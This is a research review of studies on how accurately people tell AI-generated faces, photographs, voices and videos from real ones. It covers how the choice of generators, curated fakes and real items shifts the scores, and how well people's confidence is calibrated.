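The clues that a video is fake depend on how it was made. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, compared three techniques. Text-to-video systems generate a whole clip from a description. Image-to-video systems animate a still picture. Outpainting extends real footage beyond the edges of the frame, so part of what the viewer sees is genuine. The researchers showed 87 people 36 silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds, 18 of them real and six from each technique.

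Participants recognised 79% of the image-to-video clips as AI-generated, 49% of the outpainted ones and 43% of the text-to-video ones. They also called 36% of the real clips AI-generated, so their 43% on text-to-video was barely better than guessing. Across all the AI clips they recognised 57%, which means they answered "AI-generated" for slightly fewer than half of the 36 clips. These results don't support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that viewers tended to assume clips were synthetic.

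Accuracy also varied with the subject of the clip. People recognised only about 48% of real clips of natural environments as real. They spotted outpainting most often in environment clips (61%) and least often in historical scenes (32%). Each combination of technique and subject had two clips, so one unusually good fake could change these figures a lot.

The study also cannot show that image-to-video is easy to detect in general, because its text-to-video clips came mainly from one model, Google's Veo 3, and its image-to-video clips mainly from another, Lightricks' LTX Video. A much larger project, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this limitation by using nine image-to-video generators. The researchers collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and gave the first frame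 of each to the generators, which produced 16,056 fake continuations. Twenty reviewers labelled the clips "Real", "Uncertain" or "Generated", with three reviewers for each clip.

Reviewers labelled 60.3% of the generated clips correctly and 71.9% of the real ones. They called 22.8% of the real clips generated and were uncertain about the rest. The average conceals a wide range:

| Generator | Share of clips reviewers called "Generated" |
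|---|---|
| OmniWeaving | 75.8% |
| LTX | 64.6% |
| Runway | 59.7% |
| Kling | 45.1% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% |

All of these generators used the same technique and started from the same opening frames, but recognition rates varied by 35 percentage points. The four open-source generators averaged 68.6% and the five commercial ones 52.9%, and all 20 reviewers did better on the open-source group. The reviewers also had far more practice than ordinary viewers, each judging around 2,700 clips if they shared the work evenly. Even so, 633 of the generated clips, about 4% of the total, each passed as real with five reviewers in a row.

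The first frame of these clips comes from real footage, so viewers have to look for mistakes in what happens next. A face swap changes only the face, so viewers can inspect only the face and how it fits the head and neck. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, studied such videos after a US judge asked them to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. The camera moved a lot, his face was often small or partly hidden, and both people and software struggled to tell that the video was fake.

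The researchers then built CharadesDF, a set of 500 home videos and 500 deepfakes made from them. Volunteers filmed themselves doing everyday things such as drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the team used publicly available tools to swap their faces. A hundred people judged 60 videos each and were right 78.4% of the time. Another hundred were right 74.3% of the time on DF40, an existing collection of deepfakes made from YouTube videos. The 95 detection programs tested averaged 53.7% accuracy on CharadesDF and 61.0% on DF40.

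People were therefore better than software, as in Florida, and shaky home footage did not make the task harder for them. On DF40, accuracy rose from about 67% when the face was small to about 87% when it filled much of the frame, though the trend was weaker in the home videos. The high scores also reflect the kind of fake tested. Clips made with five face-swapping tools that any amateur could use are a realistic test of whether people can spot a forged clip from an acquaintance, but we can learn little from them about how well people judge a scene that Veo 3 or Seedance 2.0 generates from scratch.

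### The media on one scale

The table compares the tests by d', calculated from each group's average hit rate and false alarm rate. The result can differ slightly from the average of individual d' scores.

| Study | Material | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | White faces, StyleGAN2 | 34% | 49% | −0.4 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Faces, StyleGAN2 | 31% | 33% | −0.1 |
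| Ivory and colleagues | Faces, Firefly | 57% | 26% | 0.8 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Voices, ElevenLabs, scripted | 51% | 44% | 0.2 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voices, ElevenLabs, mixed | 61% | 33% | 0.7 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent video, three techniques | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Manipulated talking-head video | 50% | 25% | 0.7 |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis video, nine generators | 60% | 23% | 1.0 |

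Postiglione and colleagues don't report hit and false-alarm rates, but 78.4% accuracy on an even mix implies a d' of at least 1.6. Video looks easiest on this list, where faces range from −0.4 to 0.8. Kim and Kim's portraits would extend the range for faces to about 2.1, higher than any of the videos. Including them makes faces both the hardest and the easiest material tested, depending on who made the faces and how.

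In every test in the table, people missed fakes more often than they mistook real items for fakes. False alarm rates still ranged from 23% to 49%, so people rejected a large minority of real items in all three media.

### Whether a good eye means a good ear

Ivory and colleagues had the same 172 people judge faces and voices to test whether those who are good at spotting fakes in one medium are also good at it in the other. Participants' scores on faces explained only about 2% of the variation in their scores on voices, and the link just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053, where the threshold is 0.05). The researchers conclude that detecting fakes is probably a separate skill in each medium. They add that a larger sample might make the link significant, but that it would still be too weak to matter in practice.

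The evidence for separate skills is weaker than that suggests. Each person judged only 20 real and 20 synthetic voices, and with so few items, luck typically shifts a person's d' by about 0.4. The spread of d' across listeners was 0.45, so most of the differences between them were probably due to luck. Noise in one measurement lowers its measured correlation with another, so a true correlation of about 0.4 could easily have produced the result that Ivory and colleagues got. Their experiment shows that an employer or a court can predict very little about a person's score on a short voice test from a good score on a short face test, but it leaves open whether the underlying abilities are related.

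There is evidence that spotting AI-generated images draws on a broader visual skill. Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026) describes research by Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues in which people with a strong general ability to recognise objects were consistently better at identifying AI-generated faces. Their performance was stable when the researchers retested them. Other studies have linked the same ability to finding lung nodules on X-rays and reading musical notation. This ability would explain why some people judge pictures better than others, but it wouldn't mean that they also judge voices better.

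Other personal traits matter less, or only for some media. In the Florida study, students who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking, used technology more confidently or were in a less cheerful mood did slightly better on videos. The measured traits, together with age, gender and whether the video had sound, explained about 10% of the differences between students. None of them predicted performance on the StyleGAN2 faces, on which hardly anyone showed any skill. Cooke and colleagues found that older participants did worse, especially on material with sound. Participants who said they knew a lot about synthetic media scored 51.9%, against 51.1% for those who had never heard of it.

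## How much does the result depend on the examples shown?

A detection score depends on the examples as much as on the people who judge them. With the same people and instructions, changing the fakes can move accuracy by more than 20 points, and changing the real items can move it by another ten or so. The clearest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues' test of photographs from consumer and insurance disputes, because they report results separately for each generator and each kind of photograph.

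### One score from six generators

Tan and colleagues took their six generators from LM Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. They asked each generator for one picture per description and used it regardless of how convincing it looked, repeating a request only if it failed outright. The software spread each participant's ten fakes across the generators, so the differences below can't come from one generator having viewers who were better at spotting fakes.

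| Generator | Fakes recognised | Accuracy if every fake had come from this generator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image (Google) | 48.5% | 56% |
| Flux-2-Max (Black Forest Labs) | 51.0% | 58% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 58% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image (Google) | 62.4% | 63% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 (Tencent) | 83.1% | 74% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus (Alibaba) | 93.0% | 79% |

The last column is the average of the hit rate and 64.2%, the share of real photographs that participants identified correctly, because half of each person's images were real.

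The published accuracy of 64.8% is an average over this particular list of generators. With the same participants, a test that used only the four hardest generators, whose hit rates averaged 53.6%, would have given an accuracy of about 59%, a little better than guessing. A test that used only Hunyuan and Qwen, whose hit rates averaged 88.1%, would have given about 76%.

The overall hit rate is the average of the hit rates for each generator, weighted by that generator's share of the fakes. Tan and colleagues gave every generator an equal share, which is a reasonable default but not an estimate of what people submit in real disputes. If GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image each made 45% of forged evidence and the other four generators split the remaining 10%, people would recognise about 53% of the forgeries instead of 65%.

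Participants had a slight ability to spot Gemini-3-Pro-Image's pictures, with a d' of about 0.3, compared with about 1.8 for Qwen's. Tan and colleagues describe the results for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max as indistinguishable from chance, taking chance to be 50%. But the benchmark for guessing is the false alarm rate, the share of real images that participants called AI-generated, which was only 35.8%.

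The wording of the prompt matters too, at least for older generators. *Human vs. AI* (Moeßner and Adel, 2024) tested 200 people, mostly from a university, on pictures from two systems, SDXL and Fooocus. Participants recognised 85% of the fakes made from a full sentence of about ten words and 74% of those made from a three-word prompt naming a single object. Moeßner and Adel had predicted this because they expected a detailed prompt to force the generator further from its training data and so cause more mistakes. The difference between systems was slightly larger, with participants recognising 87% of the fakes from SDXL and 72% of those from Fooocus.

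### The real items count for half the score

People's errors on real photographs also depend on the subject. These are four of Tan and colleagues' ten categories:

| Category | Fakes recognised | Real photographs called synthetic | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts and lists | 70.9% | 51.3% | 0.5 |
| Environmental damage | 72.4% | 38.6% | 0.9 |
| Electronics damage | 56.9% | 31.2% | 0.7 |
| Product defects | 64.9% | 27.5% | 1.0 |

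Categories with more false alarms tended to have fewer missed fakes (a correlation of −0.60 across all ten categories). Participants were suspicious of receipts, whether real or fake, and more trusting of pictures of broken electronics. The public would have seemed cynical in a test of receipts alone and gullible in a test of electronics alone.

Participants could also explain their answers in writing, and the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort the explanations. People who wrongly rejected a real receipt pointed to creases that didn't join up, warped edges and poor alignment, which are normal on crumpled thermal paper. When people correctly accepted a real receipt, about half of their explanations said little more than that it looked real. Tan and colleagues conclude that people notice the details on receipts but read too much into them. Another possible reason is that some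 receipts may have looked foreign to participants, who wrote 98% of their explanations in Chinese, because the real photographs came from public image collections and web searches. The researchers didn't test this.

Combining the two choices suggests how far a score could move. Real photographs of product defects mixed with Qwen's fakes would have given an accuracy of about 83%, and real receipts mixed with Gemini-3-Pro-Image's fakes about 49%. These figures are rough because they assume that people judge a real photograph the same way whichever fakes it is mixed with.

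Researchers choose their real items as deliberately as their fakes. Tan and colleagues left out studio shots and other polished photographs and chose ones with blur, bad framing and poor light, because that is how people photograph a dented car. Face studies often take their real photographs from one collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ, as Guo and colleagues and Kim and Kim both did. Its pictures are sharp and show one face each. Studies that share a source like this can agree with one another about real faces without showing much about how people judge holiday snaps, passport scans or heavily filtered selfies.

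### Hand-picked fakes

Generators produce good and bad pictures from the same prompt, and many researchers keep only some of them, a practice called curation. Pavão curated strictly because he wanted the hardest cases. He took real photographs from CC12M, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web, sampling only those whose captions began with "a man" or "a woman" and removing obvious celebrities and poor-quality images. He then used the captions as prompts for Midjourney and kept only the most realistic fakes. The final set had 120 images, half of men and half of women. His players recognised 52% of the fakes and 56% of the real photographs, but accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%.

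The website test that Kellogg Insight described, in which participants recognised 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs, used a larger and more varied set. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) explain how they built it in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. They collected 149 real photographs whose origin they could verify, made more than 3,000 pictures of similar scenes with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept 450 that didn't look AI-generated at first glance. They wanted a range of scenes, from close-up portraits to candid groups, and a range of flaws, such as malformed hands, waxy skin and shadows falling the wrong way.

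Both tests used curated fakes, so the gap of about 22 points between them doesn't measure the effect of curation. Subject matter could explain part of it, because a generator has fewer places to go wrong in a portrait. But Kamali and colleagues' participants still recognised 73% of AI portraits, far more than Pavão's players did. Pavão's fakes came from a newer version of Midjourney, and he kept only the best of several attempts. Kamali and colleagues also told people the right answer after every image, so regular players could learn. The two papers don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

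Kamali and colleagues also selected images a second time, after the test. They dropped every image that more than 90% of people had judged correctly, because they wanted to study images that left some doubt. This removed 68 fakes and four real photographs. The 76% is an average over the remaining fakes, and including the 68 easy ones would raise it to at least 78%. The difference is small, but it shows that a published hit rate can leave out the fakes people found easiest.

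To test the effect of curation, they reran the prompts behind 39 of their curated fakes at least 11 times each and showed people all 482 new pictures. The curated pictures were harder to spot than 84% of the new ones. In 35 of the 39 cases, people recognised the curated picture as fake less often than the average new picture from the same prompt. Curation lowered detection by about 8 points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly.

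The effect was largest for the most deceptive pictures. Pictures that only 30% to 50% of people had recognised were 31 points harder than their uncurated counterparts, compared with 4 points for those that more than 80% had recognised. This is partly built in, because a picture that fooled most people is by definition one of the luckiest results from its prompt, and a new attempt will usually be worse. The 31 points are therefore the advantage of a forger who makes many attempts and knows which one will work best, and someone choosing by eye gains less on average.

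Pavão defends his method by arguing that people who share AI portraits online also pick their best results. That is a fair argument about people who want to deceive, but it applies less well to the many AI pictures that people post for fun or advertisers produce in bulk. Kamali and colleagues draw a related conclusion, that the need for human selection limits how quickly anyone can produce convincing fakes. Newer generators may be removing that limit. Tan and colleagues didn't select their pictures, and their participants recognised only about half of those from three of the six generators. But those pictures showed objects instead of people, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

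Easy sets can instead inflate accuracy. Kim and Kim's 85% is far above the meta-analytic average, and *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, from the same research group, attributes this partly to a narrow, clean task in which people judged one well-lit portrait at a time. The portraits weren't trivially easy, though, since the 19 AI models that judged the same images scored between 58.3% and 92.8%. The same paper also reports that accuracy differed by age, at about 88% for people in their twenties and 66% for people in their sixties. That gap is as wide as the one between Tan and colleagues' easiest and hardest generators in the table above.

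### The same viewers on older and newer videos

Separate studies can differ in their viewers, instructions and scoring as well as their examples. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by showing the same people three sets of videos in one sitting. Two were existing collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, which rely on established techniques such as swapping faces, animating a portrait and re-syncing lips. The third was the paper's own, also called DF26, for which seven recent video generators produced whole scenes of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The generators worked from AI-written descriptions of real clips so that their videos would match the real footage. The open-source generators also made a second version of each clip, starting from the first frame of the real clip.

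Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions. The researchers didn't record who took part but estimate from the timing that about 118 different people did. In each session, a person judged 30 silent five-second clips, five real and five fake from each set, without knowing how many were fake.

| Set | Fakes recognised | Real videos recognised | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
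| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.3 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 1.1 |
| DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.8 |

People did almost equally well on the real videos from all three sets, so the drop comes from the fakes. This is good evidence that the new fakes were harder for these viewers. The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates the results. The viewers called 24% of DF26's real videos fake and 52.6% of its fakes fake, so they had a modest ability to tell them apart. Their accuracy on an even mix of the two would be about 64%. Shykula and colleagues use the 24% as the benchmark when they discuss the hardest generator, but elsewhere they call 52.6% near chance.

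The results for each generator vary even more than Tan and colleagues' did:

| Generator | Fakes recognised, made from text | Fakes recognised, made from a real first frame |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 (SpaceXAI) | 76.5% | not tested |
| Wan 2.6 (Alibaba) | 75.2% | not tested |
| Kling 3.0 (KlingAI) | 58.5% | not tested |
| Wan 2.2 (Alibaba) | 52.1% | 33.6% |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 47.5% | not tested |
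| LTX 2.3 (Lightricks) | 45.4% | 25.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (Tencent) | 42.7% | 46.0% |

Each figure rests on roughly 100 to 130 answers. Together they total 588 right answers out of 1,151, or 51.1%, slightly below the 52.6% in the main results; the paper doesn't explain the difference. Viewers were guessing only on LTX 2.3 clips that began from a real frame, which they called fake about as often as real videos. They recognised Grok Imagine's clips as fake about as often as the older fakes in CelebDF++.

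Difficulty also varied within the older sets. In CelebDF++, viewers recognised 97% of the fakes made with the HyperReenact method, but only 42% of those made with HifiFace and 44% with InSwapper. Each percentage is imprecise because it rests on only about 35 to 50 answers, but a set made only with HifiFace and InSwapper would have looked harder than DF26.

DF26 also reverses a pattern from Liang and colleagues' test of crisis videos, in which reviewers caught fakes from open-source generators more often than those from commercial ones. In DF26, viewers recognised about 65% of the fakes from the four commercial generators and 41% of those from the three open-source ones. The comparison is uneven because the platform's rules kept the researchers from using the commercial generators to make official statements or clips from real frames. But even when the open-source clips were made from text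 alone, viewers recognised only about 47% of them. A generator's popularity didn't help to predict how often people caught its fakes. Grok Imagine had the highest score of the seven on a public leaderboard of video generators, and people caught its fakes most often.

Results for the LTX family show that a generator's name alone is a poor guide to how often people catch its videos. Reviewers caught 64.6% of LTX's continuations of crisis footage in Liang and colleagues' test. In Sarfraz and colleagues' test, participants caught 79% of image-to-video clips, most of which came from LTX Video. In DF26, the figure was 25.2% for LTX clips that began with a real frame. The tests used different versions of LTX, including LTX 2.3 from March 2026, but they also used different content. A person talking for five seconds moves very little, while a flood or an explosion gives a generator many chances to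 make a visible mistake.

Mixing the three sets in one session also had a drawback. Most people called about half of their clips real, which was the true share. If some were aiming for an even split, labeling the obvious face swaps fake would have led them to call more of the subtler DF26 clips real. People who saw DF26 alone might have caught more of its fakes.

### Why more participants can't make up for few examples

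An average score is uncertain because researchers test only a sample of people and show them only a sample of items. Adding participants reduces only the uncertainty that comes from sampling people. If everyone in the world judged the same ten fakes, the researchers would know exactly how hard those ten were to detect, but little more than before about other fakes.

The size of the problem depends on how much the items differ. Kamali and colleagues' results imply that detection rates for individual fakes had a standard deviation of about 15 points, and Pavão's players had a standard deviation of 14 points in their scores. Dividing each by the square root of the number of items or people, and combining the two, gives an approximate margin of error for an average hit rate:

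| Participants | Fakes in the set | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | ±9 points |
| 5,000 | 10 | ±9 points |
| 500 | 100 | ±3 points |

Using ten times as many fakes cuts the error by two thirds, while adding participants in the same proportion makes no visible difference. Even that reduction is optimistic, because it assumes that the researchers drew their fakes at random from the material they want to describe. If they picked the most convincing ones, a larger set only gives a more precise estimate of how well people detect the most convincing fakes.

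Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when all participants respond to the same items, adding more people usually stops improving the chance of detecting a true effect at some point, and that this ceiling can be low if there are few items. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, which is about brain-imaging experiments, points out that many researchers compare five pictures with five other pictures, though few would trust a study that compared five people with five other people. Katie Wolsiefer, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, explains that an analysis that ignores differences between items can support a claim about new people only if those people see exactly the same items.

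Guo and colleagues' experiment shows how agreement between groups can mislead. It had 524 participants but only 30 fakes from each generator, spread over several tests. Before training, each person judged ten single images, about five of them fake. Two groups of just over 50 people scored 65.3% and 65.1% on StyleGAN3 faces. Both groups saw the same images, so the match shows only that the groups were alike, not that the score is precise. The finding that newer face generators are not always harder to detect is more reliable than a single score like these, because the generators ranked in much the same order in a second task, which showed different images in pairs. Fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were about 30 points easier to detect than those from StyleGAN2 in both tasks, a gap too large to be explained by a few unusual images. The smaller gap between StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD, another face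 generator, was statistically reliable in only one of the two tasks.

Video studies often have even fewer items, because videos take longer to make and to watch. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) used 20 clips of public figures, ten of them deepfakes, and showed each participant four. Even a large set may have few items in each category. Tan and colleagues had 200 real photographs, but only 20 were receipts. They report that the false alarm rate for receipts is probably between 42% and 60%. That interval was calculated as if the 119 answers were independent, but they concern at most 20 receipts, so the true uncertainty is larger. A few unusually crumpled receipts could account for part of the gap between receipts and other photographs.

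*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new but comparable items as well as new people. Otherwise, a result caused by a quirk of the original items will reappear and look like confirmation.

### What a representative set would need

Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that researchers should choose examples to make a comparison clean, without worrying whether the examples are representative or whether the effect would be the same size for others. This makes sense for a question such as whether sound helps people spot fake videos, because showing the same videos with and without sound answers it for those videos. Tan and colleagues' matched pictures and DF26's matched clips serve the same purpose. But how often people can tell real media from AI-generated media is a rate, not a comparison, and it has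 no meaning apart from the material used to measure it.

To make claims about the fakes people actually encounter, researchers would need a sample that includes each generator in the proportion people encounter it. Collecting fakes from social media seems the obvious way to get one, and Deepfake-Eval-2024 did this. Shykula and colleagues point out that such collections often lack a record of which generator made each item, so researchers can't tell why some are harder to detect. Researchers can also collect only fakes that somebody has already identified, so the most convincing ones are missing and any test built this way will overstate people's ability to spot fakes.

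Researchers can solve both problems by making fakes in the laboratory, but they then have to guess how people use the generators, including how much effort a forger makes. Kamali and colleagues' comparison suggests that the choice of effort alone can change the result by 8 to 19 points. Studies can include both first attempts and hand-picked fakes and report the results separately. Screen size and cropping also matter, as does compression, because a picture that someone has forwarded several times has lost some of the detail that gives a fake away.

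The real items need the same care and should come from the places where people see the fakes, including retouched portraits, screenshots, scans and dull or badly taken pictures. Kamali and colleagues found that accuracy on individual real photographs ranged from 28% to 92%, so a few unusual ones can shift the false alarm rate as much as a new generator shifts the hit rate.

The share of fakes also affects how often people are right when they call an image synthetic, even if their overall accuracy stays the same. Half of the images in Tan and colleagues' test were synthetic, and participants' "synthetic" answers were right about 65% of the time. If only one image in twenty were synthetic and people judged real and synthetic images as accurately as they did in the test, their overall accuracy would still be about 64%. But only 9% of their "synthetic" answers would be right, because the real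 photographs they mistook for synthetic would far outnumber the synthetic images they caught.

No set of examples can cover every combination of generator, subject, effort and format. A practical alternative is to list the categories in advance and draw a fixed number of items from each by a stated rule. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* recommends this kind of stratified sampling because researchers usually choose items unsystematically and don't record how. Tan and colleagues' grid of ten subjects and six generators comes close, but some categories have few answers, such as real photographs of household damage, with only 28 usable ones. Tan and colleagues expect new models to change their exact figures within weeks. Separate results for each generator and subject stay useful for longer than one overall score, because readers can drop generators that are no longer used and recalculate the average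 for the rest.

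## Do people know how well they can tell?

People have only a rough idea of how well they can tell. They tend to feel slightly surer when they are right than when they are wrong. But their confidence changes much less than their accuracy does between easy and difficult fakes, so they are overconfident on difficult ones and underconfident on easy ones. Studies disagree about how overconfident people are, partly because their examples differ in difficulty and they measure confidence in different ways.

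### Three forms of overconfidence

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If well-calibrated viewers say they are 80% sure about each of a hundred pictures, they will judge roughly 80 of them correctly.

In 2008 Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three forms of overconfidence, which Xue and colleagues applied to AI-generated video. Overestimation means expecting a better score than you get. Someone who expects to judge 15 of 18 clips correctly but gets 11 right has overestimated by 22 percentage points. Overplacement means ranking yourself too high among other people, such as believing you would beat 70 of 100 adults when you would beat 50. Overprecision means being too certain of individual answers, such as claiming 90% certainty about each clip while being right about 60% of them.

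People can be overconfident in one way but not another. As Xue and colleagues describe it, Moore and Healy found that people taking difficult quizzes overestimated their scores but ranked themselves too low relative to others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores and ranked themselves too high. On both, they were too certain that their estimates were accurate.

A viewer's average confidence can match her accuracy even when she is poorly calibrated. Suppose she judges 20 pictures. She says she is 60% sure about ten of them and gets eight right, and 90% sure about the other ten and gets seven right. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 75%, although she was 20 points underconfident about the first ten and 20 points overconfident about the rest.

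Expected calibration error prevents such gaps from cancelling out. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these sizes, weighting each group by its number of answers. The viewer's error is (10 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.20) / 20 = 0.20, whereas perfect calibration would give zero.

### The 2021 study behind a familiar claim

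The claim that people can't detect deepfakes but think they can comes from Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*. They showed 210 people, most of them British, 16 ten-second videos each. The videos came from a collection that was especially hard for detection software. Each had a real and a deepfaked version, and each participant saw only one of the two. Participants knew that half of their videos would be fake.

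Participants were right 57.6% of the time (d' = 0.48), which is poor but better than guessing. Some participants could win £3 for a correct answer, and others first read a warning about the harm deepfakes can do. Neither group did better than the rest.

After each video, participants gave the probability that they had judged it correctly, on a scale from 50% (a coin flip) to 100%. Their average confidence was about 78%, 20 points above their accuracy. Across videos, average confidence ranged from 74% to 83%, while accuracy ranged from 47% to 78%.

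At the end, participants estimated how many of the 16 videos they had judged correctly, and earned 50p if they were within one of the true number. They overestimated again, but by much less. The published test statistic implies an average overestimate of under a fifth of a standard deviation, which is probably about half a video, or three percentage points. On the earlier measure, they were overconfident by about 20 points.

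They also called 67.4% of the videos authentic, despite knowing that only half were. From the totals, they recognised about 75% of the real videos and 40% of the fakes. People who lean towards "real" will look much more overconfident about fakes than about real videos, because they can't lower their confidence for fakes they haven't noticed. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* reports this pattern among 195 people, who were less well calibrated on deepfakes than on real videos. The difference may come entirely from the lean towards "real", with no separate failure of self-knowledge.

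### Newer videos and a better guess

Xue and colleagues ran their test in November 2025 with clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Before watching, the 973 participants estimated how many of the 18 clips they would judge correctly and where they would rank among 100 American adults. After each clip, they rated their certainty from 0% to 100%.

| Form of overconfidence | What people believed | What was true | Gap |
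|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 61.9% of clips right | 62.5% | −0.6 points |
| Overplacement | 62.8th percentile | 50th percentile | +12.8 points |
| Overprecision | 63.7% certain | 62.5% right | +1.2 points |

Only the overplacement was statistically reliable. On average, participants thought they were better at spotting fakes than other people, but they did not reliably overestimate how many they could spot. Some may have been right about being better, because they compared themselves with American adults in general, while the researchers ranked them against one another. People who take online studies probably see more AI-generated video than the average adult, and if so, some of them would rank higher among the general public than among the participants.

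The match between expected and actual accuracy was partly a coincidence, because participants made their estimates before seeing any clips and could not have known how hard the clips would be. The same 62% estimate would have been 23 points too low for Kim and Kim's portraits, where accuracy was 85%, and 11 points too high for the news-feed test by Cooke and colleagues, where accuracy was 51%.

The average also combines people who erred in opposite directions. Xue and colleagues cite a 2026 study of manipulated videos by Fatima, Wu and Uzun, in which 22.4% of participants were overconfident and 27.6% were underconfident, which leaves half who were reasonably well calibrated. *Beyond the Naked Eye*, a summary of that study by the company OwnYourAI, reports that the 490 American participants were right 66.3% of the time.

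### Why the lowest scorers look the most overconfident

Xue and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups by score:

| Clips judged correctly | People | Accuracy | Expected accuracy | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 247 | 45% | 59% | 62% |
| 10–11 | 275 | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| 12–13 | 259 | 69% | 64% | 65% |
| 14–18 | 192 | 82% | 64% | 67% |

Accuracy rises by 37 points from the lowest group to the highest, but certainty rises by only five. The lowest group placed itself at the 59th percentile, but its average rank was the 13th. Xue et al. and Köbis et al. both connect such results to the Dunning–Kruger effect, named after the psychologists who argued in 1999 that people who lack a skill also lack the insight to notice it.

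Much of this pattern would appear even if everyone judged their own ability correctly. If all 973 people had a 62.5% chance of judging any clip correctly and expected to score about 62%, luck would still spread their scores, because each person judged only 18 clips. The unluckiest quarter would average about 48% and the luckiest quarter about 77%. A table like the one above would then show the bottom group as 14 points overconfident and the top group as 15 points underconfident.

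This is regression to the mean. People selected for an extreme score have usually had some luck, good or bad, and tend to score closer to the average next time. Real participants do differ in ability, but the spread of Xue and colleagues' scores suggests that luck caused roughly two thirds of the variation. If so, the lowest group would score about 57% on a fresh set of clips and the highest about 69%. Compared with those figures, the lowest group's certainty was about five points too high, instead of 17, and the highest group's was about two points too low, instead of 15. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the clips were about equally difficult, but it accounts for most of the pattern in the table.

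Köbis and colleagues found a correlation of −0.475 between accuracy and overconfidence, and acknowledged that such results are often "partially mechanical". Overconfidence is the estimated score minus the actual score, so a low actual score automatically raises it. Researchers could avoid the problem by using half of each person's answers to sort people into groups and the other half to measure their accuracy.

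Luck can't explain the average overplacement, because good and bad luck cancel out across the whole sample. Luck also doesn't fully explain why people judge their own accuracy so poorly. The published figures from Xue and colleagues imply a correlation of only about 0.13 between participants' expected and actual accuracy, and allowing for luck in the scores would raise it to only about 0.2.

### Confidence in single answers

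Knowing which of one's answers to trust is different from knowing one's overall score. A viewer who is right 65% of the time could still be useful if they had little confidence in most of the answers they got wrong.

Tan and colleagues found that people judging the photographs from consumer and insurance disputes were more accurate when they were more confident. Accuracy rose from about 30% at a confidence rating of 2 out of 7 to 82% at a rating of 7. The 30% figure is probably based on few answers, since the average rating was 5.18, but the overall trend is clear.

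To measure calibration, the researchers converted the ratings into probabilities. A rating of 1 (guessing) became 50%, each further step added 8.3 points, and a rating of 7 (complete certainty) became 100%. The average rating of 5.18 corresponds to about 85%, which is 20 points above the participants' accuracy of 64.8%. The expected calibration error, which averages the size of the gap at each level of confidence, was also 0.20. It would have been larger than the overall gap if underconfidence at some levels had offset much of the overconfidence at others, so participants must have been overconfident at nearly every level.

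Tan and colleagues nonetheless describe the participants' confidence as well calibrated. It was better calibrated than the confidence of the four AI models they tested, whose errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.54. But people who said they were completely certain were wrong almost one time in five, which is a high error rate for a judgment that might settle an insurance claim.

To check how much information the confidence ratings added, the researchers also combined each answer with its rating into a single score for how synthetic the image looked. A synthetic image got a higher score than a real one 69% of the time. The answers alone would give about 65%, if ties count as half. Faster answers also tended to be more accurate. Participants were right 72% of the time on the fastest fifth of their answers, which typically took 12 seconds, and 61% on the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes.

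Xue and colleagues' participants had a weaker sense of when they were right. Judging by the spread of their ratings, they were only about five points more certain of their correct answers than of their wrong ones.

In a small study of scam calls, listeners' confidence did not seem to be a useful guide to their accuracy. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 Americans 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds from the openings of four invented scams, such as a call from a bank about a compromised account. Two synthetic voices and two American men each performed their scripts in a calm and an urgent tone. Listeners answered "AI", "human" or "uncertain". Their d' was close to zero, meaning they could not tell the synthetic voices from the human ones.

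Bhatti and colleagues report an accuracy of 37.5% and describe it as worse than guessing, but they counted every "uncertain" answer as wrong. A listener who answered "uncertain" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest would also score 37.5%. The d' of zero, which means no ability to tell real from fake, is the better summary.

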